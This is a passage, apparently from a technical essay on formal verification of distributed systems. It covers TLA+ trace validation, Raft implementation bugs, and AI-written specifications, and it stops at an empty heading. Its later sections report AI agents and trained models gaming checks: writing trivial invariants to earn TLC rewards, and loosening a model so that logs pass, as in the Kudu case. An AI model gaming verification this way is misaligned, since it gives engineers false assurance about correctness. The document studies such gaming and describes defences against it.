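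Brooker uses prototypes, formulas and simulations instead, but each has drawbacks. Prototypes take too long to build when a team wants to compare many designs, formulas become difficult for complex systems, and simulation results depend heavily on their assumptions. He wanted a tool that could check a model and then predict its performance from real data. Brooker and Desai later described a step toward such a tool. Engineers can add probabilities to TLC's search and use the same model to estimate waiting times as well.

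Two years after the first essay, Brooker argued that engineers who build large distributed systems without formal methods are probably wasting time and money. His main reason is that finding a design flaw in a model costs less than rewriting code. Software teams can start building before they have finished designing, so they often discover design flaws only after they have written the code.

The essays are compatible, because a method can be the cheapest way to answer half of a designer's questions and still leave the other half open. But the claim about cost rests on Brooker's experience at Amazon, not on a measurement. Hall reports that engineers on a project that used formal methods throughout found 57 errors in the specification while designing the system's architecture, and that only one specification error survived into operation. Hall doesn't compare this with a similar project that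 didn't use formal methods.

### Where the break-even point lies

Galois carries out formal methods projects for clients, but *What Works (and Doesn't) Selling Formal Methods* reports that in most sales conversations the company doesn't find a project that would help. Unlike Wayne, who thinks people don't see the point of formal methods, Galois thinks engineers are mostly rational about costs and benefits, and that many projects cost more than they are worth to the client. Galois would benefit from wider use of formal methods, which makes these concessions more convincing.

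Many clients already plan for bugs. One maker of high-assurance systems saw no benefit in making them more reliable because it neither won nor lost sales over reliability. It cared much more about its compliance tests, which it had to write by hand and which slowed its releases. Clients also want results early. A few tests will usually find a few bugs, whereas a proof may be worth little until it is finished. Galois therefore finds it hard to recommend a proof to a client that has hardly any tests.

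Much of this applies more to proofs about code than to TLA+ models, which can produce a counterexample within weeks. But the costs and benefits of a model can be compared in the same way, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose a specification takes an engineer four weeks, at $5,000 a week. Suppose also that there is a 10% chance that the design contains a serious bug that the specification would catch and that would otherwise cause an incident costing $300,000.

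Expected gain = 10% × $300,000 − 4 × $5,000 = $10,000

The specification is just worth writing. The next table changes one figure at a time and leaves the other two as they were:

| Input | Low value | Expected gain | High value | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weeks spent | 2 | $20,000 | 8 | −$10,000 |
| Chance of a serious bug | 2% | −$14,000 | 20% | $40,000 |
| Cost of an incident | $10,000 | −$19,000 | $10 million | $980,000 |

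Any of the three can change the answer, but the cost of an incident matters most because it varies so much between services. If an incident costs $10,000, spending four weeks on a specification loses money even if there is certain to be a bug. If an incident costs $10 million, the same work pays for itself as long as the chance of a bug is above 0.2%.

Between these extremes, the decision often depends on the chance of a bug, which is the figure teams know least about. Five of the six specifications in Amazon's table had revealed bugs, but engineers had chosen difficult systems to specify, and not every bug would have caused an incident.

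With the original figures, the break-even cost of an incident is $200,000. If the team already has a simulator that would catch half of these bugs, the remaining chance is 5% and the break-even cost doubles to $400,000. If instead the specification saves two weeks of rework, as Brooker would expect, the break-even cost halves to $100,000. Language models that help to write specifications could also reduce the break-even cost. A company that could not survive the incident should be willing to spend more than this calculation suggests, for the same reason that people buy insurance.

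### When specification pays

A formal specification is most likely to be worth the effort when an error could destroy data or stop a service that many others depend on, and when several processes change the same data in an order that nobody controls. The requirements should be stable enough to write down. The best time to write the specification is before the team writes the code or attempts a risky optimisation. A team that has never tested its error handlers should usually test them before writing a specification.

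Even then, a specification need not cover the whole system. In the newsletter Computer Things, Wayne recommends applying formal methods only to the part most important to get right, which also keeps the cost down. Brooker looks for tricky distributed protocols and security boundaries where customers would clearly benefit from better code, and he uses TLA+ or P only about once every couple of months. A team that builds a website on somebody else's well-tested database may never have such a problem.

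## How can anyone tell that the code matches the specification?

TLC checks a model of a system, but engineers write the code separately, so the code may not match the model. Before the DynamoDB outage, the code no longer matched its correct design, and Amazon's early TLA+ users admitted that they did not know whether their code implemented their designs. Engineers now have several ways to check whether code matches its specification, but each is partial.

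### Bugs in a proven protocol

Raft is a good test of whether a correct design leads to correct code, because few protocols have had more scrutiny. It has a proof on paper, a TLA+ specification, a machine-checked proof and a detailed guide for programmers written by its authors. In 2026, TW Lim and two colleagues at the company Antithesis nevertheless reported bugs in every Raft implementation they had tested, including HashiCorp Raft, Aeron Cluster, OpenRaft and MicroRaft. Antithesis sells a testing platform, so it profits when people conclude that proofs are not enough. Its report gives details for only one library, HashiCorp's, but they are specific enough for anyone to compare with the public code.

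In the test, a client sent random commands to three servers, and each server kept a running hash, a short fingerprint of all the commands it had executed. Antithesis ran the test in a deterministic simulator that delayed messages and cut connections. In one run, the three hashes agreed after 243 commands. Then one server executed a different 244th command from the other two, which Raft is supposed to prevent.

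The cause was an optimisation in HashiCorp's library. The Raft paper assumes that a server finishes handling one message before it starts on the next. The library mostly works this way, but it uses a separate thread for heartbeats, the empty messages that a leader sends to show that it is still running. A heartbeat can also carry a newer term, so this thread can change the server's term while the main thread is busy with something else.

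Suppose server C votes for A in term 5 and then for B in term 6, but its vote for A arrives late. A then becomes leader for term 5, although B already leads term 6. Raft can handle this because the other servers reject messages from an old term. But suppose a heartbeat from B arrives while A is preparing a log entry for a client's command, and the separate thread raises A's term to 6. A's main thread then labels the entry with term 6 and sends it. B may have put another command in the same position, also labelled with term 6. Raft treats two entries with the same position and term as identical, so different servers can commit different commands there, and their data diverges.

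The other two bugs stop servers from making progress. In one, a flag can stay set if a leader loses its position while handing over to a chosen successor. If that server becomes leader again, it refuses all client requests until somebody restarts it. The other bug involves snapshots, which replace a long log with a copy of the resulting data. The Raft paper's rules require a server, in some cases, to discard its old log after receiving a snapshot. HashiCorp's library kept the log, so the server could reject the leader's next entries, receive the snapshot again and repeat this forever. Raft's TLA+ specification covers neither snapshots nor planned handovers.

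Differences like these are common. *Multi-Grained Specifications for Distributed System Model Checking and Verification* (2024) attributes them largely to optimisations that nobody adds to the model. For example, ZooKeeper, a coordination service, carries out one indivisible action of its protocol as several concurrent operations. A model of the protocol alone cannot reveal a bug that depends on the order of those operations.

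Even a faithful model becomes outdated when programmers change the code, and they get no warning because the old model still passes TLC's checks. The developers of etcd, a widely used key-value store, wrote a TLA+ model of their Raft library to compare it with the code. According to Antithesis' *Verifying formal models of Raft implementations* (2026), which reports proofs about new models of the etcd and HashiCorp libraries, even that model is now out of date.

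### Checking a log against the model

Trace validation compares the model with what the program actually did. Engineers add statements to the code that log each important step, run the program, and ask TLC whether the model allows the logged sequence. Cirstea, Kuppe and colleagues (2024), in *Validating Traces of Distributed Programs Against TLA+ Specifications*, explain the technique with two-phase commit, a protocol in which a coordinator commits a transaction only after every participant has reported that it is prepared. A simplified version with two participants, R1 and R2, needs these two actions:

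```
Receive(r) == /\ ~done /\ r \in sent
              /\ prepared' = prepared \cup {r}
              /\ UNCHANGED <<sent, done>>

Commit == /\ ~done /\ prepared = {"R1", "R2"}
          /\ done' = TRUE
          /\ UNCHANGED <<sent, prepared>>
```

Here `sent` contains the participants that have sent their report, `prepared` contains those the coordinator has heard from, and `~` means "not". Suppose both participants have sent their reports when logging starts, and two runs of the program produce these logs:

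| Line | Accepted log | `prepared` in the model | Rejected log | `prepared` in the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Receive(R1) | R1 | Receive(R1) | R1 |
| 2 | Receive(R2) | R1, R2 | Receive(R1) | R1 |
| 3 | Commit | R1, R2 | Commit | The model allows no such step |

The rejected log comes from a program that counts reports without remembering who sent them. R1 waited too long for an answer and sent its report again, so the coordinator counted two reports and committed. Merz's slides *Trace Validation for TLA+* show Java code with this mistake. In this run the commit did no harm because R2 was prepared, and a test that checked only the outcome would have passed. The same code would also commit if R2 had not finished its work.

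TLC needs only a small addition to the model. A new variable holds the number of the current log line, and each action gets an extra condition:

`TraceCommit == IsEvent("Commit") /\ Commit`

`IsEvent` is true only if the current line records a commit, and it moves on to the next line. TLC then searches as usual, although the log rules out nearly every step. If S is the set of behaviours that the model allows and T is the set that the log could describe, TLC accepts the log when at least one behaviour belongs to both:

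S ∩ T ≠ ∅

A rejected log produces no counterexample, because no behaviour of the specification matches the whole log. Engineers instead look at the longest partial match and the line where it ends, which is line 3 in the example.

### What a log leaves out

Programs often can't log everything, because a value may be too large or encrypted, or reading it may disturb the program. TLC can try every value that the model allows for the missing data, but this takes longer. Cirstea and colleagues checked a 73-event log of two-phase commit with 12 participants. TLC explored 74 states when the log recorded all variables and events, and 2.5 million when it recorded only event names. Depth-first search, which follows one possibility to its end before trying the next, reduced this to about 27,000 because it can stop at the first complete match.

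Missing values can also make TLC accept a log it should reject. If the rejected log above recorded only "Receive, Receive, Commit", TLC could fill in R2 as the source of the second report, and it would accept the log. But Cirstea and colleagues needed only event names to find the counting mistake in a run with 16 participants, and it took less than a minute.

A step in the program may not correspond to exactly one step in the model. In many Raft implementations, a server that receives new log entries from a leader with a higher term updates its log and its term together, but Raft's specification has a separate action for each change. TLC can now join two actions into one to match such a step. If the program logs an event that changes nothing in the model, the engineer can treat it as a stuttering step. If the engineer allows too many of these exceptions, the check will also miss real bugs.

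Trace validation covers only the code that runs. A 2026 article published by ACM SIGOPS, the operating systems group of the Association for Computing Machinery, describes a check of a lock in the Asterinas operating system. The results for one of the lock's actions were empty because no test had used that part of the code. The article also warns that traces can't be used to check details the model leaves out. If a model represents a server's log only by its length and the term of its last entry, no trace can show whether the server handled an entry in the middle correctly.

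A finite log also can't establish liveness, so Cirstea and colleagues don't address it. Another problem is that a model that allows almost anything will accept almost any log. *Specula* (Cheng, Su and colleagues, 2026) uses AI agents to add the logging and repair the model automatically. It therefore runs the model checker as well, so that the agents can't succeed just by loosening the model.

Cirstea and colleagues found mismatches in every program they tried, but not all of them were bugs. One program, of about 500 lines, passes a token around a group of computers to detect when they have all finished their work. Two of its mismatches arose because the program and the model divided steps differently. Another arose because the program let a computer send a message to itself, which the model needlessly prohibited. They then found a real mistake, which was that the computers kept passing the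 token after all of them except the one that started the token had finished. Since then, thousands of logs have passed the check against the model.

### Six bugs at Microsoft

The most thorough published use of trace validation is on Microsoft's Confidential Consortium Framework (CCF), which runs applications whose data must stay safe even from the people operating the machines. Its consensus protocol started as Raft but has changed so much that Raft's proofs no longer apply. *Smart Casual Verification of the Confidential Consortium Framework* (2024) describes how Howard, Kuppe and colleagues wrote a TLA+ specification for the protocol years after the code was written.

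Different people had worked on the specification and the code, and they understood the protocol differently. Before trace validation, the team corrected errors that existed only in the model, while the code contained bugs that no check of the model could find. Adding the log statements took about a day. Getting most of the logs accepted took two engineer-months, spread over four months, partly because the team had to extend TLC. The work on the consensus protocol uncovered six serious bugs:

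| Bug | Possible result | How the team found it |
|---|---|---|
| Counting votes across old and new memberships together | Two leaders in one term | Model checking for 48 hours on 128 processor cores |
| Committing entries from an earlier term | Loss of committed entries | Comparing code and model by hand |
| Treating a refusal as progress | Committing entries too early | A rejected trace, then a random search of the model |
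| Reacting wrongly to an outdated message | A server deletes committed entries | A rejected trace |
| Confirming more entries than the leader had sent | The leader counts entries that may differ from its own | Trace validation during work on the previous bug |
| Shutting down a removed server too early | The cluster stops for good | Random search after correcting the model |

The second bug broke the Raft rule that a leader may commit only entries from its current term, because the programmers had left out the check. Their first repair passed all the tests, and they added it to the product. Months later, they had to model this part of the code more accurately for trace validation, and a random search then showed that the repair was unsafe.

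Trace validation directly exposed three of the six bugs. The most telling is the one that could delete committed entries, because existing tests already triggered it without failing. They checked for errors only at chosen points, whereas TLC compared every logged step with the model.

Microsoft fixed all six bugs before they affected customers. The code that counted votes incorrectly was already in production, but it caused no harm because operators happened to add and remove servers one at a time.

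Trace validation now runs automatically whenever developers change CCF's code, about 16 times a week. This is the most direct remedy for outdated specifications, because a change that makes the code differ from the specification can fail a check within hours if a test exercises it. The team has also begun to update the specification before the code, starting with a new kind of message.

### Why MongoDB gave up

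Two MongoDB engineers had earlier tried the same thing and failed. They aimed to check logs from all the server's tests against all its TLA+ specifications, according to *eXtreme Modelling in Practice* (Davis, Hirschhorn and Schvimer, 2020). They began with a 345-line model of how servers learn which entries are committed. The replication protocol had 423 handwritten tests, and 120 of them failed as soon as tracing was on. After ten weeks, the engineers had checked logs from five handwritten tests and one randomised test. Only one of the five handwritten tests passed, and they cancelled the project.

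Logging was the hardest part. A MongoDB server runs many threads, so the logging code had to hold several locks at once to record a consistent state, and taking them in the wrong order could leave threads waiting for each other forever. Solving this took about a month.

The model was also too abstract. It assumed that a new leader replaced the old one instantly, but in the real system two leaders can briefly coexist. It also treated the election term as a single number that every server knew. The engineers added or changed 252 of the 345 lines to make the model match the code more closely. This raised the number of states from 42,034 to 371,368 and TLC's running time from 2 seconds to 14 minutes.

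One mismatch was a real fault that the engineers already knew about. The code counted a new server's copy of an entry towards the majority before that copy was safe on disk. Trace validation found the fault immediately, but it stopped four steps into the log and left 2,683 steps unchecked. The engineers also realised that very little of their work would carry over to the next specification.

Howard et al. and Cirstea et al. attribute MongoDB's difficulties to its engineers not letting TLC fill in missing values and not joining actions. The engineers had considered logging less but feared that this would hide bugs. They later thought it might have saved effort with little downside. But better technique may not fully explain why CCF had less difficulty. CCF's consensus code has about 2,200 lines, while MongoDB's replication protocol has tens of thousands. CCF's test program also ran its servers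 one step at a time with a single clock, which avoided most of the trouble with locks.

MongoDB (2025), a retrospective by one of the engineers, still recommends trace validation. It advises starting with a model that matches the code, correcting each mismatch immediately, and logging network messages instead of the internal state of a multithreaded server.

### Generating tests from the model

The same MongoDB study reports a success with another product, Realm Sync, which let mobile apps edit data offline and merge their changes later. Suppose an array contains 1, 2 and 3. One phone changes the third element to 4 while another removes the second. After merging, both phones should have 1 and 4, so the change to the third element must now apply to the second position. Six kinds of array operation needed 21 such merging rules, written in about 1,000 lines of C++. MongoDB was rewriting the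 server in Go, and the two versions had to merge changes identically.

Hirschhorn translated the C++ rules into TLA+ almost line by line. TLC crashed when one client swapped two elements and another moved an element, because the rule for that case recursed endlessly. The C++ code had the same bug despite years of use and extensive randomised testing. MongoDB decided to stop supporting swaps.

Hirschhorn then had TLC write out every state it could reach with three clients, each making one change to a three-element array. A short program turned each of the 4,913 behaviours into a C++ test, with the starting array, the changes and the expected result. The engineers measured how many of the code's branches, the alternative paths at each decision, these tests reached:

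| Tests | Number | Branches reached, out of 86 |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 36 | 18 |
| Fuzzer | About 8 million runs | 79 |
| Generated from the model | 4,913 | 86 |

Every generated test passed, as one would expect, because the model was translated from the code being tested. The only reported bug came from model checking. The tests were more valuable as a standard for the new Go version. The whole project took one engineer four weeks.

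It worked because the merging code was small and self-contained. The same inputs always gave the same result, and the order in which clients synchronised made no difference. A test for a replication protocol would also have to control when each message arrives and when each server fails. Several research tools now do this. Mocket makes Java programs follow a chosen behaviour, but engineers first have to add a fair amount of code by hand. SandTable instead intercepts the program's calls to the operating system, so it works with several languages. According to Howard and colleagues, SandTable would not work with CCF, which encrypts its messages before they reach the operating system.

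Trace validation checks whether the model allows what the code did, while a generated test checks whether the code can produce a particular behavior that the model allows. If the model allows more than one choice, the code may always make the same one and still be correct. A generated test that requires a different choice would then fail without revealing a bug.

MongoDB has since returned to test generation for WiredTiger, its database's storage engine. In the slides *TLA+ modeling of MongoDB transactions*, Demirbas explains that the new model separates the storage layer from the protocol for transactions that involve several machines, so engineers can test the storage engine against its own small part of the model. This avoids one of the earlier problems, a specification whose boundaries did not match those of the code.

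Amazon uses a related method for Cedar, a language for describing who may access what. Brooker and Desai report that engineers wrote one version in Dafny and proved security properties about it, and wrote a second version in Rust for customers. The engineers test whether both versions give the same answers. The proof covers the Dafny version, and the tests provide evidence, but no guarantee, that the Rust version has the same properties.

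### Checking systems in production

Customers produce combinations of events that tests miss, and a running system can log those too. Amazon built PObserve, which checks logs against P specifications after the fact, for use in both testing and production. Brooker and Desai argue that this makes a specification much more valuable, because the work of checking a design remains useful after release. They do not report how many bugs PObserve has found or how much overhead the logging adds.

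Antithesis also cites Datadog, which sells monitoring software, as an example of connecting TLA+ models to production software. Datadog has described how it continuously validates formal specifications.

Production logs cover more situations than tests, but a check that runs afterwards may find an error only after it has done damage. Cirstea and colleagues suggest that a monitor could eventually check each step as it happens and block unsafe ones. The monitor would have to be fast enough not to delay customers, and somebody would have to decide what the system should do when a step is blocked. Detailed logging also adds overhead. CCF's developers switch it off in the version that customers run, so they can validate traces only in tests.

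This kind of monitoring could help with a fault like the DynamoDB race. If a log recorded an Enactor doing something that the design ruled out, engineers would learn that the code had drifted from the design, even if no customer had noticed a problem. They could not learn this from a model of the design alone. But to monitor the Enactor this way, they would first need a specification of it.

### Writing the code and the proof together

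All of these checks compare a sample of the code's behaviour with a model, whereas a proof about the code itself can cover every execution. Two research projects published in 2015, IronFleet at Microsoft and Verdi at the University of Washington, produced such proofs for working distributed systems.

IronFleet's programmers wrote three descriptions of each system in Dafny: a short specification of what it should do, a protocol, and the program. They proved that the program refines the protocol and that the protocol refines the specification. They also had to justify treating a server's step as indivisible, the assumption that HashiCorp's library broke. They required each server to finish receiving messages within a step before sending any, and Dafny checked that the code did so.

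IronFleet produced a key-value store and a replication library based on Paxos, and it proved liveness as well as safety. The 3.7 person-years that Wayne cites also went into writing nearly 40,000 lines of proof and developing the method.

Verdi uses Rocq and proves only safety. Programmers can first prove a system correct under simple assumptions, such as a network that delivers every message exactly once. Verdi then adds mechanisms to handle lost or repeated messages, and a proof that the original guarantees still hold. The team used Verdi to build an implementation of Raft and prove it safe.

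Howard and colleagues do not know of either project being used outside universities and research. They chose trace validation for CCF partly because they already had 63,000 lines of C++ and did not want to rewrite them. An organisation starting a small, critical component from scratch has no existing code to rewrite, so it can more easily choose a language that supports proofs.

Even then, the proof covers only part of what runs. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, reviewed and tested IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, a verified framework for key-value stores. They found 16 bugs, some of which could crash servers or return wrong results:

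| Where the bugs were | Number |
|---|---|
| Unproved code that connects the program to the network, the disk and its clients | 11 |
| Specifications | 3 |
| Tools that check the proofs | 2 |

The researchers found no mistakes in the distributed protocols of the verified research systems. This is encouraging, because the proofs were meant to prevent protocol mistakes, and Antithesis found such mistakes in ordinary Raft libraries. But the two results can't be compared fairly, because the research systems had fewer features and far fewer users, and the two groups tested in different ways.

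The 11 bugs in the connecting code arose because the proofs rested on false assumptions about the outside world, such as how the operating system handles files or messages. Rocq and Dafny cannot check such assumptions unless someone also supplies a description of the operating system. But the code that depends on these assumptions is small, so it is a good target for tests. Fonseca and colleagues built testing tools for these parts of a verified system, and the tools could detect 13 of the 16 bugs automatically.

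## Can AI write specifications that find bugs in real systems?

Microsoft spent two engineer-months making CCF's logs and specification agree, and MongoDB's engineers gave up on a similar effort after ten weeks. More teams could run such checks if a language model wrote the specification and connected it to the code.

Coding agents that can read a system's code, run the system and run TLC have found dozens of bugs that developers have confirmed. Even strong language models have failed most of the published tests when given only an English description of the system.

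### From English to TLA+

In *Can LLMs Write Correct TLA+ Specifications?*, Bisharat, Ortiz and colleagues (2026) tested 30 language models on public examples from the TLA+ Foundation. They collected 205 specifications, kept most for examples and tuning, and used 26 for the test. Each language model received the comments from a specification and had to write the TLA+. TLC then checked the result using a configuration file, which sets the constants and names the properties to check.

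The headline pass rate of 8.6% is an average over 25 open-weight models, which anyone can download, using the most successful of four prompts. Together, the models passed in 56 of 650 attempts. The best model, a version of DeepSeek R1 with 8 billion parameters, passed on 14 of the 26 specifications, while a version almost nine times as large passed on none.

The other three prompts produced no passes. But by the researchers' count, problems with the test setup, such as TLC failing to find a file, caused at least 97% of those failures, so the zeros are weak evidence about the language models. In a separate experiment with one of these prompts, GPT-5 passed on seven specifications, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 on three each, and Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-4o on one each.

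*TLA+-Bench* (Bisharat, Nazari and colleagues, 2026), a larger test by some of the same researchers, shows how much scores depend on the grading. It used 100 specifications and longer descriptions written by AI. The strongest language model tested, Claude Opus 4.5, wrote TLA+ that parsed 87% of the time but passed TLC only 16% of the time. Its TLC pass rate rose to 26% when the prompt included the names that the configuration file required. Open-weight models passed at most 1% of the time.

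TLC also accepts worthless specifications. A model that never leaves its starting state may satisfy every invariant, and an invariant that is just `TRUE` cannot fail. The overall pass rate was 18.7% when the researchers supplied the names and accepted such cases. It fell to 1.7% when they withheld the names and required both a model that left its starting state and a property that could fail.

### Training a language model with TLC

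This weakness matters even more when TLC's verdict is a training reward, because a language model can learn to write empty specifications. In *TLA-Prover*, Spencer, Bisharat and colleagues (2026) first trained OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b on 1,053 specifications that had passed their checks. They then gave it broken specifications to repair and rewarded it according to how many more checks each repair passed.

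The last check was meant to stop cheating. A program made a small change to the invariant, such as reversing a comparison, and TLC had to find a violation of the changed version. An invariant consisting only of `TRUE` fails this check because no such change makes TLC report a violation.

Before training, the language model passed none of 30 held-out problems. It passed four after the first stage of training and nine, or 30%, after the second. All nine also passed the cheating check. With only 30 problems, each one changes the pass rate by 3.3 percentage points.

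The successes were mostly small specifications. TLA-Prover solved two of the three problems in each of mutual exclusion, scheduling and workflows, but none in communication, concurrency or transactions. Letting it try again with TLC's error messages did not help, because it kept making the same mistakes.

The cheating check also catches only the crudest cheating. In the DNS model, the invariant `live \in 1..MaxPlan` would pass the check because TLC would immediately report a violation of its negation. But the invariant also holds in the faulty design, so it would never reveal the race.

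### Do language models remember the answers?

Little TLA+ is public, so a language model may have seen a test's answers during training. Researchers often check for this by renaming everything in a task, and conclude that the model was relying on memory if its score falls. In *ALIAS*, Bisharat, Nazari and colleagues (2026) tried this on 111 tasks from *TLA+-Bench* and found that the score can fall even when the model wasn't relying on memory.

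One of the tasks describes a barrier, which makes processes wait for each other before continuing. Its configuration file requires properties called `TypeOK` and `BarrierProperty`, but the description mentions neither name. `TypeOK` is a common name in TLA+, so a language model might guess it. After the properties were renamed, the file required `Octvcq` and `Bvwcdylhaazalut`, which nobody could guess. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote five specifications for the renamed task, and all of them behaved correctly but failed because of the names.

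The researchers therefore also graded by behaviour. They matched up the variables of the two specifications and used TLC to check that each allowed what the other did, whatever the names. This worked for 90 of the tasks:

| Language model | Grading | Original names | Random names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Exact names required | 28% | 18% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | By behaviour | 38% | 35% |
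| GPT-5 | Exact names required | 9% | 7% |
| GPT-5 | By behaviour | 11% | 11% |

Most of Opus 4.8's drop therefore came from the grading. The remaining three points could come from memory, the difficulty of unfamiliar names, or chance. To separate these, the researchers trained copies of two open-weight models, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B and Gemma 4 31B, on different halves of the tasks. Training on a task raised the chance of solving it by about eight points, so memory can help. But renaming also lowered Qwen's score by about five points on tasks it had not been trained on, and memory cannot explain that drop.

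Memorization may still have helped Opus 4.8. Renaming leaves a specification's structure unchanged, and the descriptions still mention well-known algorithms such as Paxos. A language model could reproduce a memorized structure with the new names.

The 38% for Opus 4.8 is the highest score for a general-purpose language model in these larger tests, but it may already understate what AI can do, because none of the four studies tested newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 or Claude Fable 5.1. By late October, both had solved every problem in Vals AI's *ProofBench* (2026), a benchmark of formally verified mathematical proofs. This suggests greater skill with formal languages, but the benchmark doesn't cover TLA+ or measure how well the models would specify a distributed system.

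### From code to TLA+

A team with an existing system can give the language model the code, which contains details that an English description would leave out, but getting the model to use those details is difficult. In a May 2026 article published by ACM SIGOPS, researchers describe asking Claude for a TLA+ specification of etcd's Raft library. Claude's specification parsed and ran in TLC, but it was the one from the appendix of the Raft paper. Such a specification could not reveal a bug like the one in HashiCorp's library, which came from a separate heartbeat thread that is not in the paper.

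The researchers built a benchmark called SysMoBench to detect this problem. It contains eleven systems:

- three locks and a queue from the Asterinas operating system
- the Raft libraries of etcd and RedisRaft
- ZooKeeper's leader election
- the replication protocol CURP, as implemented in Xline
- a queue, a lock server and a key-value store produced by PGo, a research compiler

The SysMoBench documentation gives the four phases and their weight in the overall score:

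| Phase | What it checks | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax | The specification parses | 15% |
| Runtime | TLC can run it | 15% |
| Conformance | Its actions match steps logged from the real system | 35% |
| Invariants | It satisfies invariants written by experts | 35% |

The conformance phase is a form of trace validation that handles each logged step separately. It checks whether the corresponding action in the model can lead from the state before the step to the state after it. The check can therefore continue after a mismatch, unlike MongoDB's, which stopped at the first one. The researchers also get a separate result for every action.

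For the invariants phase of SysMoBench, experts wrote the invariants as templates, and a language model other than the one being tested adapts them to the names in each specification. SysMoBench therefore measures how well AI can describe a system, but not how well it can work out what the system should guarantee.

According to the SIGOPS article, leading language models scored close to 100% on syntax but averaged about 46% on conformance and 41% on invariants. They did well on the simple locks, but some of their specifications for the Raft libraries and other complex systems would not run.

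### Reciting the textbook

The article's main example is Claude Sonnet's specification of how ZooKeeper's servers elect a leader. Servers send each other votes and can change their votes in later rounds. The real code stores votes in a table with one entry per sender, so a new vote replaces the old one. Sonnet's model instead added every vote to a set:

`recvVotes' = recvVotes \cup {newVote}`

Suppose server B votes for A and then, in a later round, for C. The real table contains only B's vote for C, but the set in the model contains both. If the model counts the votes for A without excluding old ones, it could elect A using a vote that B has already changed. Textbook specifications commonly collect every message in a set, but old messages are often harmless there.

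Sonnet's model also contained the opposite kind of error. Each server keeps a clock that records its current election round. When a message arrives from a later round, the real code first moves the clock forward and then processes the message. In the model, the action for handling a message had this condition:

`m.electionEpoch <= logicalClock[s]`

Here `m` is the message and `s` is the server receiving it. If the server is in round 1 and the message comes from round 2, the condition is false, so the action cannot happen. The model therefore excludes a step that occurs in every election in the real system.

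Extra behaviours in a specification cause false alarms, because TLC may report a sequence that the code could never produce. Missing behaviours hide bugs, because TLC never explores what follows from them. A specification with either error can still parse and run, so it can pass half of SysMoBench's phases.

### The leaderboard

Scores in SysMoBench's leaderboard data from April 2026 are much higher than those in the article. Gemini 3.1 Pro leads the language models with 86.6% overall, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 with 82.8% and GPT-5.4 with 79.8%. The eleven language models average about 70% on conformance and 62% on invariants. Claude Sonnet 4.6's overall score on RedisRaft is 25% in the article and 75% in the leaderboard data.

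The reason for the difference is unclear. The scores come from a table labelled "repaired", so the researchers may have corrected the specifications or the scoring first. A comment at the top of the file still describes the numbers in it as placeholders, so the exact ranking is doubtful.

One entry, Specula, has full marks on all eleven systems in both the article and the data. It uses a coding agent instead of asking a language model for a specification in one go. Several of the researchers who developed the test also built Specula, so a stronger test is whether it finds bugs that other developers recognise.

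### How Specula builds a specification

Specula gives a coding agent such as Claude Code a fixed procedure and a set of tools. The agent first works out what the system should guarantee by reading its code, comments, tests, bug reports and earlier versions. It must cite evidence for every invariant it writes.

The evidence matters because real systems often depart from the textbook protocol on purpose. Raft requires a committed entry to be on disk on a majority of servers. MongoDB has a faster setting that counts an entry as committed when most servers have it in memory, even if not yet on disk. The textbook invariant would have produced false alarms here. The agent found the change in MongoDB's history that introduced this behaviour and wrote a weaker invariant, which requires only that a server never report an entry as committed before the entry is in its own log.

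The agent then writes a reference model of the code, using the invariants to decide what to include. For Papaya, a table that many threads can use at once, one invariant is that no entry gets lost. The model therefore includes the table's slots and the pointers in them, but not the hash function that chooses a slot.

A reference model may have too many states to search, so the agent also writes a smaller model for each scenario in which a bug seems likely. In ScyllaDB, a distributed database, the agent found that developers had fixed related pieces of code several times in inconsistent ways. It wrote a model for a scenario in which a server loses its vote during a membership change, and this led to the discovery of a previously unknown bug that can stall reads.

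A scenario model may switch off some actions or combine several steps into one. For example, a model of how an outdated leader in etcd might answer a read leaves out crashes and replaces the election with one step that picks a valid leader. In principle, the reference model allows every behavior that a scenario model allows, so any violation in a scenario model is also a violation in the reference model.

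### Why validation and model checking need each other

Next, the agent checks the system's logs against the model (trace validation) and repairs the model or the logging when a log fails. An agent that only has to make logs pass can do so by making the model too permissive, which human experts had little reason to do.

An AI agent introduced an error into a model of the Raft code in Kudu, a data storage system, while trying to make an execution trace pass validation. A follower should remove entries from its log only if they conflict with new entries from the leader, but the agent let the follower overwrite the end of its log every time it received entries. Trace validation accepted the change. TLC then found that a delayed message could remove a committed entry, so two servers could disagree about committed data. The agent corrected the model so that the follower removed only conflicting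 entries.

The repaired DNS design shows why both checks are necessary. An agent could make logs pass by letting `Apply` set the record to any plan, but TLC would then find a behaviour in which the record points to a deleted plan. The agent could satisfy `NeverEmpty` by removing the clean-up from the model, but then any log containing a clean-up would fail. To pass both checks, the model has to allow what the real system did and exclude the states that the invariants prohibit.

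If the code has a bug, an accurate model will also violate an invariant. The agent must then decide whether the model, the invariant or the code is wrong. Cheng and colleagues expect the process to correct a wrong decision. If the agent mistakes a real bug for a modelling error and changes the model to exclude the bug, trace validation should reject the change.

But trace validation can do this only if a log contains the behaviour the agent excluded. In the faulty DNS design, ordinary logs would probably never show an old plan overwriting a new one. If an agent added the missing comparison to `Apply`, its model would pass both checks and hide the bug. Using both checks therefore makes it harder for an agent to loosen a model unnoticed, but protects less against a model that is too strict.

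### From a counterexample to a bug

TLC first searches each scenario model breadth-first up to a set depth, then runs long random behaviours to look for deeper errors. A violation is only a suspected bug, so the agent must reproduce it in the real code by writing a test that forces events into the order of the counterexample.

To make the code follow a counterexample, the agent starts with ordinary client requests. If they aren't enough, it adds delays between requests, then sets up conditions such as the data left by a crash, and finally adds delays inside the system's own code. It may not insert an impossible state, call private functions directly or change what the code does. If the code can't follow the counterexample, the agent goes back to repairing the model.

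The agents reproduced 47.5% of the violations as real bugs, dismissed 48.8% after finding evidence that the model or invariant was wrong, and left the rest for the user to judge. A developer who received the counterexamples directly would therefore have spent much of their time investigating mistakes in the specifications.

The agents also made many mistakes before this stage. They had to repair the model for all 48 systems the researchers tested, the invariants for 36 and the logging for 33. More than 90% of the errors in models and invariants took one round to fix. The hardest to fix was an invariant for SONiC, which runs network switches. The agent assumed that two gateways would never both be on standby, and needed four counterexamples to learn when this is legitimate.

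### What Specula found

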